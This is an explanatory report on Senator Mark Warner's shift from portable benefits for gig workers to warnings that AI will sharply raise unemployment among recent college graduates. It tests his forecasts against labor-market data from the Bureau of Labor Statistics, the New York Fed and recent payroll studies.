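# Mark Warner's warnings about AI displacing workers and entry-level jobs

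## Warner's case before the AI warnings: gig work, portable benefits and training, 2015 to 2024

Mark Warner, a Democrat, co-founded the wireless company Nextel and served as governor of Virginia before winning election to the US Senate in 2008. Since 2015 he has argued that American law and benefits lag behind changes in work. He first made this argument about the gig economy, in which people who are not employees of a firm work for it job by job, often through an online platform. Much later he made it about artificial intelligence.

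Much of the American safety net reaches people through an employer. Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935, funded by taxes on employers. Most states require employers to carry workers' compensation, which covers injuries on the job. When the government held down wages during the Second World War, firms competed for workers by offering health insurance, and tax law has favored employer coverage ever since. Warner (2015), in *Making the on-demand economy work better for more people*, used his own family to describe how retirement benefits had changed. His father spent 40 years with one company and retired on its pension, Social Security and savings. Warner's own generation got the 401(k), an account that employer and worker both pay into but that promises no fixed income. Many younger people who work several gigs get no benefits from any employer.

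Independent workers, who earn as contractors or freelancers, lack most benefits tied to employment. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group, lists what an employee in Massachusetts can claim and a contractor cannot: paid sick leave, paid family and medical leave, unemployment insurance, workers' compensation and an employer's contribution to Social Security. Many contractors do have health insurance. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), 74.2 percent of independent contractors had coverage from some source in July 2023, compared with 84.9 percent of workers in traditional arrangements. Spouses' policies, government programs and individual plans make up for much of the missing employer coverage, but there is no such ready substitute for unemployment insurance.

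### The argument of June 2015

Warner set out his case on June 4, 2015, in a speech at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. The Hill's *Warner lays out policies to help ‘on-demand’ contractors* called him the first lawmaker to propose a significant slate of policies on gig work. Two weeks later, Warner (2015) made the same case in the *Washington Post*, in *Asking tough questions about the gig economy*. He wrote that as many as a third of American workers were piecing together two or more on-demand jobs. The platforms treated them as contractors and so paid nothing toward their insurance or retirement. These workers might do very well until they fell ill or ran short of work, and then public programs would have to support them.

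The argument is that the company and its customers save the cost of insurance today while the taxpayer carries the risk, so it applies to prosperous freelancers as much as to poor ones. Warner's example in *Warner addresses challenges and opportunities of the growing 'Gig Economy'* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2015) was someone whose income drops from $100,000 to nothing. In a *Washington Post* interview, *No one in Washington is talking about the problems* (Kang, 2015), he divided the workers he had in mind into three groups: young people who liked the variety, older workers who had lost good jobs in the recession, and people who had always lived this way and called it "just getting by." The last group already relied on government help when they could get it. The op-ed doesn't estimate the cost to taxpayers, so a reader could accept its logic and still not know whether the sum was large.

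Warner suggested several models for portable benefits without choosing one. One was the hour bank, which the building trades had used for 60 years. A carpenter who works for several contractors banks the hours with a third-party fund, which provides benefits based on total hours, so no single contractor has to run a plan. A driver who splits the week between Uber and Lyft could do the same. Warner also suggested copying the Affordable Care Act's health-insurance exchange for disability cover and workers' compensation. Another proposal was to ask customers to contribute, through an extra line on the bill or by directing part of a payment or tip into a fund for workers.

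Warner left open who should run such a scheme and whether workers should have to opt in or opt out. The second choice matters because people who feel safe tend to skip voluntary cover, and he expected taxpayers to pay when those people had bad luck.

He also declined to say whether Uber drivers were employees under existing law, a question then before the California courts. He said the three statuses used in labor rules (employed, unemployed and self-employed) no longer fit, and suggested that Congress might create a new category. The Hill pointed out that the companies would probably prefer a new category to a ruling that made all their contractors employees.

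Warner's request for better data had the quickest result. He noted that estimates of the contingent workforce ranged from three million people to more than 50 million. *Senator Warner Addresses the Opportunities and Challenges of the ‘Sharing Economy’*, published by his office, recounts that he wrote to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Labor in September 2015. In January 2016 the Labor Department announced that it would revive its Contingent Worker Supplement, a set of extra questions in the monthly household survey that it had last asked in 2005.

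### The pilot bill and its critics

In December 2015 Warner and Mitch Daniels, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched the Future of Work Initiative at the Aspen Institute, a policy organization. In *The Future of Work*, Warner and Daniels (2015) promised to study hour banks and online benefit marketplaces. By January 2017 they had proposed a "Benefits Innovation Fund" that would pay cities, states, companies, labor groups and nonprofits to try out portable benefits, which workers keep when they change jobs.

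Warner and Representative Suzan DelBene of Washington turned the idea into the Portable Benefits for Independent Workers Pilot Program Act that May. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Legislation to Test-Drive Portable Benefit Models Introduced in the House and Senate* (2017) outlines the bill, and the text of the 2023 version, U.S. Congress' *Portable Benefits for Independent Workers Pilot Program Act*, provides the details. The Secretary of Labor would award $20 million in competitive grants, with $15 million for designing and testing new models and $5 million for evaluating or improving existing ones. Only states, local governments and nonprofits could apply.

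A pilot had to offer benefits that full-time employees commonly get, such as injury cover, health insurance, disability cover, training or savings, and workers had to be able to keep them when they changed jobs. Firms, workers or both could fund the benefits. A plan that offered only retirement benefits did not qualify. The Secretary would consider whether a model could be expanded nationwide, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report on the results, including how the benefits affected workers' pay. The effect on pay was a concern because a firm that contributes to a benefit fund may pay less per job.

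The bill's definition of who counted was very wide, covering anyone who was not a "traditional full-time employee" of the hiring entity. The bill does not define that phrase.

The Freelancers Union, Lyft and the delivery company Postmates welcomed the 2017 bill. Warner reintroduced it in 2019, 2022 and 2023, with Republican co-sponsors including Todd Young of Indiana. The 2023 version went to the Senate's health and labor committee on May 18, the day it was introduced. Congress Docket's *Portable Benefits for Independent Workers Pilot Program Act* (2023) lists no later action.

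In 2017 Sharon Block, a labor specialist at Harvard Law School who had earlier worked at the Labor Department, called the bill a serious attempt to help people who lack basic protection. But she argued that employees had won their benefits by acting together, and that giving gig workers similar benefits without any means of bargaining for more would provide only a minimal safety net. One remedy was to let beneficiaries elect some of a fund's board members. The Aspen proposal behind the bill had recommended encouraging this, but Warner's version dropped it.

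Warner does not seem to have answered her publicly, and the 2023 text still has no such rule. The bill would not bar a nonprofit with worker-elected trustees from winning a grant, so the complaint is about what it fails to require.

In 2023, NELP raised a different danger, citing a Massachusetts bill under which delivery companies would pay 4 percent of a driver's earnings into a portable account while the law permanently classified the drivers as contractors. If the drivers should have been employees, they would lose more than they gained. NELP asked Congress to ensure that federal money could not subsidize such arrangements. Warner's bill contains no such safeguard, and adding one mattered more than lengthening the list of eligible benefits.

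James Bacon, a Virginia blogger and freelancer, doubted that Congress had anything to fix. He argued that contractors could already buy health and disability insurance and open retirement accounts, and that many valued their freedom over the security of a job. He wanted evidence of harm before legislation. Warner had told Kang that he did not want to impose a "top-down solution" from Washington, and his proposal was only a pilot that no worker had to join. Both points answer part of Bacon's objection.

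Later data partly support both men. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in July 2023, 80.3 percent of independent contractors preferred their arrangement and only 8.3 percent wanted a traditional one. But workers who prefer contracting may still want health insurance, and contractors' coverage rate trailed that of traditional workers by more than ten percentage points.

### How the numbers held up

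Warner's "one-third" figure referred to different groups of workers at different times. In the *Washington Post* it meant people piecing together several on-demand jobs. In the Richmond op-ed a few days later it meant people who "moonlight or have a second job." By 2017 his office was applying it to everyone in temporary, contract or on-demand work.

The revived federal survey produced a much smaller estimate. The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024), show the share of employed people whose main job falls in each category. A "contingent" job is one that is temporary or that the worker does not expect to last. Contingent workers may also be counted in one of the other rows.

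| Type of work, percent of employed | Feb 2005 | May 2017 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Independent contractor | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| On-call | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Temporary help agency | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Provided by a contract firm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last four rows together make up about a tenth of the workforce in each year. Contractors were a slightly smaller share in 2017 than in 2005, before Uber existed, and by 2023 they had returned to their 2005 share. These figures are hard to reconcile with Warner's 2015 description of gig work as the fastest-growing area of work in the country.

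The 2017 result surprised specialists too. Block recalled that the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger had run their own version of the survey and found a rise from 10.1 to 15.8 percent, and that she had expected the official count to confirm the growth. She said the official count's main limitation was that it covered only a person's main job, so it missed employees who drive for Uber in the evening.

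The 2023 round partly closed that gap with questions about second jobs. About 2.4 million people had a second job in one of the four alternative arrangements. Even if none of them overlapped with the 16.3 million who had such an arrangement in their main job, the two groups together would make up less than 12 percent of the employed. The survey may miss people who take gigs only occasionally. The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to ask about a four-week period in its July 2026 round, according to its *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026). It also ran the survey in May 2025, but the July 2023 results are the latest it has published.

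A third is defensible only as a count of everyone who does any freelance work. *38% of American Workers Earn Money From Gig Work* (O'Bannon, 2026) counts 64 million people on a similar definition. The Gig Economy Data Hub, which collects such estimates, lists both the broad private surveys and the roughly one in ten workers who depend on gig work for their main income. The smaller number is more relevant to Warner's argument, because a salaried employee who sells crafts at the weekend usually has a safety net already. Yet the 2023 bill still cited a study that put the contingent workforce at 40 percent in 2010, and it still quoted Katz and Krueger, five years after the Labor Department had produced a far lower count.

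In the introduction to her interview with Warner, Kang credited "some economists" with the prediction that about half of all workers would be freelancers or contractors by 2020. The prediction is sometimes linked to Warner, but the line was Kang's. It was wrong on any of these measures, since even the 2026 figure of 38 percent is well below half.

### From gig work to automation

Warner's argument began to include automation through the Aspen project. The project's January 2017 report, *Toward a New Capitalism*, examined automation alongside global competition and pressure for short-term profit. In an accompanying op-ed, Warner and Daniels wrote that contracting, outsourcing and automation cut business costs and made good jobs harder to find. Their remedies now included training as well as benefits.

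In November 2018, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner & Coons to Introduce Bill to Promote Lifelong Learning* (2018) cited the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, for the claim that automation would require up to a third of American workers to learn new skills or find new occupations by 2030. The office's *Warner Re-Introduces Bills to Prepare Americans for the Future of Work* (2019) repeated the estimate in February 2019, attributing it to "one recent study." The figure is the top of a range, and it combines workers who learn a new program in their current job, which is routine, with workers who have to leave their occupation and may lose years of earnings.

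The February 2019 package contained four bills: the portable benefits pilot, a measure to help the self-employed get mortgages, the Investing in American Workers Act, which offered employers a tax credit for training, and the Lifelong Learning and Training Account Act. Under the last, workers and employers could pay into a state-run savings account, and the federal government would match their combined contributions dollar for dollar, up to $1,000 a year. The money could pay for training that led to a recognized credential beyond high school, and workers would keep the account when they changed jobs.

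The House version, U.S. Congress' *Lifelong Learning and Training Account Act of 2019* (2019), capped private contributions at $2,000 a year and stopped them once the balance passed $15,000. The match shrank for workers earning more than $72,000 and ended at $82,000. LegiScan's *US SB539* (2019) records that the Senate bill died in committee. Warner and his co-sponsor, Chris Coons of Delaware, reintroduced it in April 2022, citing the same McKinsey estimate.

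These terms show that Warner then thought automation would hit people on low and moderate incomes who were already some way into their working lives. The match began only in the year after a worker turned 24, so a 22-year-old graduate would not have received it. An Aspen Institute brief on such accounts mentioned entry-level jobs at risk, but those jobs were in retail.

### AI without the job losses, 2023 and 2024

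When generative AI became a political subject in 2023, Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and he treated it mainly as a matter of security and misuse. That September he wrote to President Biden asking for a program to recruit engineers, designers and product managers who understood AI to work for the government, on the model of the US Digital Service, a federal unit that brings in technologists. *Warner Calls on President Biden to Launch Initiative* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023), the release that reproduces the letter, does not mention job losses. It lists his other work on AI that year: letters to company heads about secure systems and malicious use, questions to Google about tests in medical settings, and a complaint about chatbots that gave advice on worsening an eating disorder.

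The May 2023 announcement of Warner's portable benefits bill, *Lawmakers Reintroduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Legislation to Test Portable Benefits* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023), discusses part-time and contract work in much the same terms as in 2017 and never mentions AI. He does not seem to have made a notable statement on AI and employment in 2024 either. His first widely reported forecast about graduates appeared in November 2025 in *AI Risks Leaving 25% of New College Grads Jobless, Senator Says* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2025). By March 2026, he was saying that AI differed from the upheaval of globalization because it would reach white-collar jobs (Fortune, 2026).

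## The warning about graduates: what Warner forecasts and why

In an interview with Bloomberg on November 17, 2025, Warner predicted that AI could push unemployment among recent college graduates to as much as 25 percent within two to three years. Birnbaum and Seddiq noted that the latest rate was 9.3 percent for degree holders aged 20 to 24. Warner also said the rate could go from 9 percent to "20, 25%" in an undated video called "Shutdown Season," which PolitiQuote's *I think that could go to 20, 25%* transcribes. The video may be slightly older than the interview, since its title suggests that he recorded it around the federal shutdown of October and November 2025.

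Warner's forecasts for graduate unemployment rose in March 2026. He said he feared a rate of 33 to 35 percent at a conference on AI and education run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Asterisk of Optimism* (2026). At the Hill and Valley Forum, where Washington policymakers meet Silicon Valley executives, he offered to bet anyone in the audience that the rate would reach 30 or 35 percent, as Munis reported in *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (2026). He gave a figure of 30 percent in an interview for Big Technology Podcast's *Senator Mark Warner* (2026) and again at the conference covered in Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* (2026).

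| Date | Venue | Starting rate | Predicted rate | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 17, 2025 | Bloomberg interview | 9.3% | up to 25% | 2 to 3 years |
| Feb 23, 2026 | Office opening in Arlington, Virginia | none reported | sharp rise, no figure | 2 to 7 years |
| Mar 2026 | AI and education conference, Washington | 9% | 33 to 35% | 2.5 years |
| Mar 24, 2026 | Hill and Valley Forum | 5.6% (Munis's figure) | 30 or 35% | 2 years |
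| Mar 25, 2026 | Big Technology podcast | about 9% | 30% | none given |
| Apr 16, 2026 | Semafor World Economy | none reported | 30% | 2 years |
| Jun 11, 2026 | Senate Banking Committee hearing | about 9% (Sina's figure) | 30% | reports conflict |
| Jul 21, 2026 | Senate floor speech | none given | no figure | 5 years |
| Jul 23, 2026 | Call with Virginia reporters | none reported | no figure | 2 to 5 years |

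The June hearing was the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Dogwood's *AI to Cause Recent College Grad Unemployment to Hit 30% by 2038* gives 2038 as the deadline for 30 percent unemployment, while Sina's *美参议员警告AI将致毕业生失业率飙至30%* (2026) gives 2028. The Sina item, which is in Chinese and dates from the day after the hearing, does not name the venue. The earlier year fits better with Warner's other statements, since all his other deadlines for a specific rate fall between November 2027 and November 2028.

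The predicted rate rose while the deadline hardly moved. Warner explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected. In March he said the transition would be "exponentially bigger and quicker" than he had believed five months before. He does not seem to have published a calculation for any of the figures. The size of the predicted increase also depends on the starting rate. Thirty percent is a little more than triple 9 percent, but more than five times the 5.6 percent that Munis used. Warner was running for re-election in 2026 and had told Bloomberg that he meant to bring AI to the campaign trail, so a memorable number had some use in his campaign.

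### The argument, from junior tasks to angry parents

Warner told the podcast's host, Alex Kantrowitz, that business is the most popular major at many public universities and that its graduates often spend a couple of years as junior analysts. "Those jobs are gone," he said. He was more careful in his Senate speech, saying that many of the jobs most vulnerable to generative AI were entry-level posts in fields such as business, finance, marketing, software development and customer support (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026).

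To show that AI can already do such work, Warner points to the market's reaction to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. New Claude products shook the software business in early 2026 and then human resources, and he argued that markets don't move that fast unless investors expect an industry to change fundamentally. But investors may sell a software company's shares because they expect customers to drop its product, which can happen without any employer replacing a junior analyst. Someone at a midsize company gave Warner a more direct example, a back-office function that had once taken 23 people and now took three.

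That company shrank an existing team, but Warner expects much of the damage to come from hiring that never happens. He described a nationally known law firm that had decided to hire no first-year associates while it waited to see how AI worked out, though his account leaves it unclear whether the firm withdrew offers it had already made. He also said that several "big brand name firms" had halved or ended their intake of interns or first-year hires. Firms could plausibly start with junior hiring, because leaving a post empty requires no severance pay or announcement. Warner told reporters in July that the government should count positions that employers never offer, as Belmore reported in *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers, worker displacement* (2026). The official unemployment rate already includes graduates who keep looking for work, so it would reflect a hiring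 freeze but would not show the cause.

All these companies are unnamed, and Warner heard the stories in private, so nobody else can check how many jobs they involve, whether the 20 back-office workers moved to other posts, or whether the law firm was short of business. Warner acknowledged in WTOP's *What kind of impact is AI having on jobs right now?* (2026) that the evidence is "almost all anecdotal", and said some firms had hired too many people after the pandemic and were now cutting back. That would reduce junior hiring even if AI had no effect. Overhiring explains the back-office reduction less well, unless most of the 23 workers had little to do.

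In March he suggested the hiring season before the May graduation as an early test, saying it would be "very telling." Fairlie and Wu found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike that June, July or August compared with earlier summers. This counts against his remark that the analyst jobs are already gone, but it doesn't refute a forecast for 2028.

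Warner also worries about what happens to a profession that stops hiring beginners. On CNBC he asked how anyone would reach "that mid-career spot" if firms cut the jobs that lead to it, as Fore reported in *Unemployment could hit 25% among recent grads and trigger ‘unprecedented’ social disruption* (2025). He offers no evidence for this concern. An obvious objection is that firms will still need experienced people and so will have to train some. Legal Tech Monitor suggested that firms could use AI to bring juniors up to a senior standard faster. But training is expensive, and any one firm can save money by hiring people its rivals have trained. If enough firms do this, the supply of mid-career staff shrinks even though every firm wants them. The shortage would appear years after 2028, so it would add to the harm Warner fears but doesn't make his unemployment figure more likely.

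The figure depends more on timing. Warner expects AI to create new industries and jobs, but AllMind's *1 in 4 College Grads Could Soon Be Unemployed, Senator Warns* summarizes him as saying that these may not appear for about five years. He has not explained the five-year estimate, and in other appearances he has put the disruption at "three to five" years or "two to five to seven." He argues more generally that displaced workers don't feel the gains from a new technology immediately. He expects electricians, plumbers and others who build data centers to do well soon, though he told Kantrowitz that their numbers would be relatively small. He has also asked industry leaders what young people should train for, and according to ARLnow's *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI*, he said, "They don't really know either."

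Even a five-year gap would not by itself produce 30 percent unemployment. Graduates who can't get professional jobs may work in shops or restaurants, and official statistics count them as employed. Economists call them underemployed if their jobs don't normally require a degree. Warner's forecast would come true only if a very large share of graduates kept searching without accepting such work, or if other jobs were scarce as well. He has not said which he expects. This is the largest gap in his argument, because AI could severely damage the entry-level professional market and still leave the unemployment rate far below 30 percent.

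Warner expects graduates with student debt and no job to be angry, along with their families. In March he imagined parents asking why they had spent $200,000 on an education. By June, according to Sina, he had raised the sum to $250,000 and included grandparents among the angry. In another undated video, transcribed in PolitiQuote's *I'm working on how can we end up getting the AI companies*, he called the prospect "economic chaos." He fears that populists on the left and right would then join forces to shut down AI development, and that China would take the lead.

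He has some evidence for the hostility. Kantrowitz read him an NBC News poll in which 57 percent of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and Warner replied that data centers would be the first target. Voters held these views while graduate unemployment was still well below 30 percent, so a backlash could come even if his forecast is wrong.

### Do executives hide what they expect?

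Warner believes business leaders expect larger job losses than they admit. At the Hill and Valley Forum, he said Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI "evangelists" were deliberately softening their predictions. He told the Semafor conference that most chief executives described bigger losses to him in private than in public because they worried the news would "freak people out." He told WTOP that some had told him they feared a backlash.

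The public record supports part of this. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and by January 2026 he was writing of "unusually painful" disruption without giving a number. But he may have stopped repeating the first forecast because he had begun to doubt it. When Kantrowitz asked Warner what his view was based on, Warner mentioned AI executives only briefly and then talked about the law firm, the interns and the back office. Those stories are about employers that use AI, so they aren't evidence of what Amodei or Altman privately believes.

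Executives can also have reasons to exaggerate. An AI company that predicts its product will replace office staff is advertising the product, and an employer that has made mistakes may look modern by blaming AI for its layoffs. Altman has called this "AI-washing." Jack Dorsey, the technology executive, attributed a 40 percent staff cut to AI, but Warner said "we won't know for sure" whether this was true.

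Munis also cited a survey in which chief financial officers expected to lose about 502,000 roles in 2026, or 0.4 percent of some 125 million. If they answered confidentially, they had little reason to hide anything, and the result counts against Warner. But the survey covers all kinds of jobs over a single year, and a company could stop hiring graduates while keeping its total headcount steady.

Warner's claim would be stronger if internal hiring budgets showed deeper cuts to junior posts than a company had announced, or if an executive repeated the private forecast under oath. It would be weaker if confidential surveys matched the same executives' public statements, or if the firms he has in mind kept hiring graduates at a steady rate. Without such evidence the claim is hard to use, because people who treat every public reassurance as concealment can never learn from one that the danger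 is smaller than they feared. *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*, in Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology, gave a reason for caution, noting that three years after ChatGPT appeared, the mass job losses some people had predicted had not come and national unemployment was 4.4 percent.

### From drivers without benefits to graduates without jobs

Since 2015, Warner's concern has shifted from drivers, carpenters and freelancers who had work but no sick pay or unemployment insurance to would-be analysts, accountants and lawyers who may have no work at all. His earlier proposals do not cover this second group, because graduates who can't find work have no hours to put in an hour bank, and most new graduates would have been too young for the federal match in his 2019 training accounts.

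In the "Shutdown Season" video, Warner compared the job losses he expects with those of the 1990s in Southside Virginia, but said that this time they would fall on recent college graduates. As he often puts it, these graduates did everything right. Many followed the advice of politicians like him, who presented a degree or a technical skill as protection against economic change.

One piece of that advice was to learn to code. Warner now says it was well intentioned but "completely the wrong answer," because coding jobs were among the first that AI threatened. He dates the mistake to only three or four years ago. At the Semafor conference he suggested, partly to provoke a response, that someone should pay first-year students to switch from business to nursing. His experience with coding is a reason to distrust any confident list of safe careers, including his own, and nursing could turn out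 to be the same kind of mistake. An October 2025 report from Senator Bernie Sanders, which Fore described, listed nursing among the skilled occupations where automation could bring significant cuts.

Warner told the Semafor audience that he had gone from "interested" to "concerned," then to thinking AI was "a big thing," then to "oh my gosh," and finally to "literally, hair on fire." His record fits this account. His main letters and releases on AI in 2023 did not mention job losses. By July 2026 he was telling Virginia reporters that AI was changing faster than even its proponents had expected six or nine months before.

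Warner calls himself an "AI optimist with a big asterisk." He expects medical advances, higher productivity and, eventually, new kinds of work, but he is alarmed about the next several years. This is why he wants industry to help plan and pay for the transition but opposes attempts to halt the technology. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop all construction of AI data centers until strong national safeguards were in place, Warner called the idea "idiocy." He later regretted the word but stood by his judgment, and said that the tools were already out in the world.

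## How the forecast compares with data on young graduates

Warner's 9 percent and the 5.6 percent in Munis's article are both real unemployment rates for young graduates, but they cover different groups. The 9 percent comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* series for people aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree. The 5.6 percent matches the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers ages 22 to 27 and includes people with higher degrees. The rate is usually lower for the older group because it includes people who have worked for five years, while many in the younger group are looking for their first job.

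Both series use the same monthly household survey. The Bureau publishes each month's raw result. The New York Fed leaves out people still enrolled in school, seasonally adjusts the results and averages them over three months, as Poleg explains in *Graduate unemployment*.

| | Bureau of Labor Statistics | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 20 to 24 | 22 to 27 |
| Degree | bachelor's | bachelor's or higher |
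| Seasonal adjustment | no | yes |
| Period covered by each figure | one month | three-month average |
| Rate used as a starting point | 9.3% (August 2025) | 5.6% (March 2026) |
| Rate in summer 2026 | 7.8% (August) | 5.2% (third quarter) |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics series varies widely from month to month. It dropped from 7.3 percent in February 2026 to 4.3 percent in March, then reached 8.9 percent in June. Some of this variation is seasonal. Fairlie and Wu, who studied graduates aged 22 to 25, found that unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. The survey also reaches relatively few people in such a narrow group, and splitting the group further makes the swings larger. For men alone, the rate was 13.0 percent in August 2025 and 9.0 percent in November.

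In March 2026 Warner told WTOP that roughly 9 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, citing data from 2025. That figure was from late summer, and by March the rate in the same series had fallen by more than half. Comparing the same month in both years is fairer, and shows a decline from 9.3 percent in August 2025 to 7.8 percent in August 2026. The New York Fed's rate also fell, to its lowest level in more than a year, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). So graduate unemployment fell in the first nine months after Warner's first forecast.

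Young graduates are still worse off than before the pandemic. The New York Fed put their unemployment rate at 3.6 percent in March 2019, two points lower than in March 2026. Ember, in *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years*, called the spring of 2026 the worst for young degree holders since the depths of the pandemic.

### What 25 or 30 percent would require

Warner's forecasts of specific unemployment rates have target dates from late 2027 to late 2028. A rise from 9.3 to 25 percent among graduates aged 20 to 24 would multiply their rate by about 2.7, and a rise from 5.6 to 35 percent would be an increase of about 6.3 times. The Bureau's rate would have to climb 17 points between August 2026 and August 2028 to reach 25 percent. The New York Fed's rate took seven years to rise two points.

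How quickly people leave unemployment is another way to judge the forecast. According to a Cleveland Fed study reported by HR Dive, 37.1 percent of unemployed graduates aged 22 to 27 found work or stopped looking in an average month from June 2024 to June 2025. If that pace still holds and unemployment is steady at about 5.2 percent, roughly 1.9 percent of the young graduate labor force leaves unemployment each month and about as many people enter it.

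If the same number of people kept becoming unemployed each month, the share leaving unemployment each month would have to fall from 37 percent to about 6 percent for the unemployment rate to settle at 30 percent. The average spell of unemployment would lengthen from under three months to more than a year. Mass layoffs could produce the same rate with a smaller drop in the share leaving.

### How a bad job market could leave the rate low

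The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Level* series generally counts people without work only if they were available for a job and had made specific efforts to find one in the previous four weeks. A graduate who gives up looking, or who starts a master's degree and stops searching, is no longer counted.

Few graduates seem to have given up looking for work so far. Fairlie and Wu built a broader measure of unemployment that adds graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them raises the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but even this measure shows no statistically significant increase in summer 2026. Waldron found in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* that the share of young graduates working or looking for work fell by only 0.8 points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 2.6 points among young people without degrees.

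Underemployment, which also keeps graduates out of the unemployment count, affects far more people. The New York Fed estimated that 41.5 percent of recent graduates were underemployed in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). By the third quarter the rate had risen to 42.5 percent, while unemployment had fallen. Some graduates may have stopped waiting for professional work and taken other jobs, though a one-point change over two quarters is weak evidence. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the labor movement, noted in *Class of 2026* that underemployment was still lower than after the Great Recession. The New York Fed also cautions that underemployed graduates aren't always in badly paid or unskilled work.

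### Where young workers have lost ground

The best evidence for Warner's account of junior hiring comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment in higher- and lower-ranked occupations through June 2026.

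From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap on the same measure was 15 percent in July 2025. The study's earlier headline figures of 13 and 16 percent aren't comparable with these because they came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

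Two details fit Warner's argument closely. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs or resignations. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where AI mainly helps people do their own work, employment is flat or rising. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, perhaps because AI is better at written knowledge than at what people learn on the job.

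But a 19 percent gap in exposed jobs doesn't mean 19 percent unemployment, since many young people found work in less exposed occupations. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2 percent below its November 2022 level. The sample also includes workers without degrees and overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the new results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys and shrinks when they account for education. Part of the gap also predates the spread of generative AI. They present the results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

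The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) looked at the whole workforce and found much less. Its dissimilarity index measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation for today's mix of jobs to match an earlier one. The mix was changing slightly faster than in past periods, but the change had begun before AI was widely used. An update in October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

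Yale's result is compatible with Stanford's because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who did the Stanford study, also found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in their sample grew about 6 percent from November 2022, and employment grew about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Unemployment insurance claims in California offer one check on layoffs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, matched these claims to the claimants' occupations and found no statewide surge from AI-exposed jobs through May 2026. But after ChatGPT appeared, claims rose and stayed high among college-educated workers in those jobs and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. By September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was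 falling, by 4 or 9 percent depending on the measure of exposure. These figures can't measure Warner's main concern, however, because graduates who have never been hired usually lack the earnings record they need to claim.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, tried to count the jobs that were never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes the findings. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average,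 while the share across the broader economy barely changed.

The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The decline also started only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganized their work around it. The job postings are a better test of Warner's claim because they separate junior jobs from others, and they show a modest drop.

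### Other explanations, and "AI-washing"

The November report named higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes of the shortfall. Warner has conceded that the latter may be a cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment generally but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August revision strengthened that argument by showing that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

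In another *Class of 2026* post, EPI attributed the rise in unemployment among young workers to low hiring across industries. It pointed out that the information sector, which has lost jobs, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. It also found that unemployment had risen for young workers with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in AI-exposed jobs. This is a good argument against treating AI as the main cause of the overall rise, but a weaker one against the payroll study, which compares people of the same age in different occupations.

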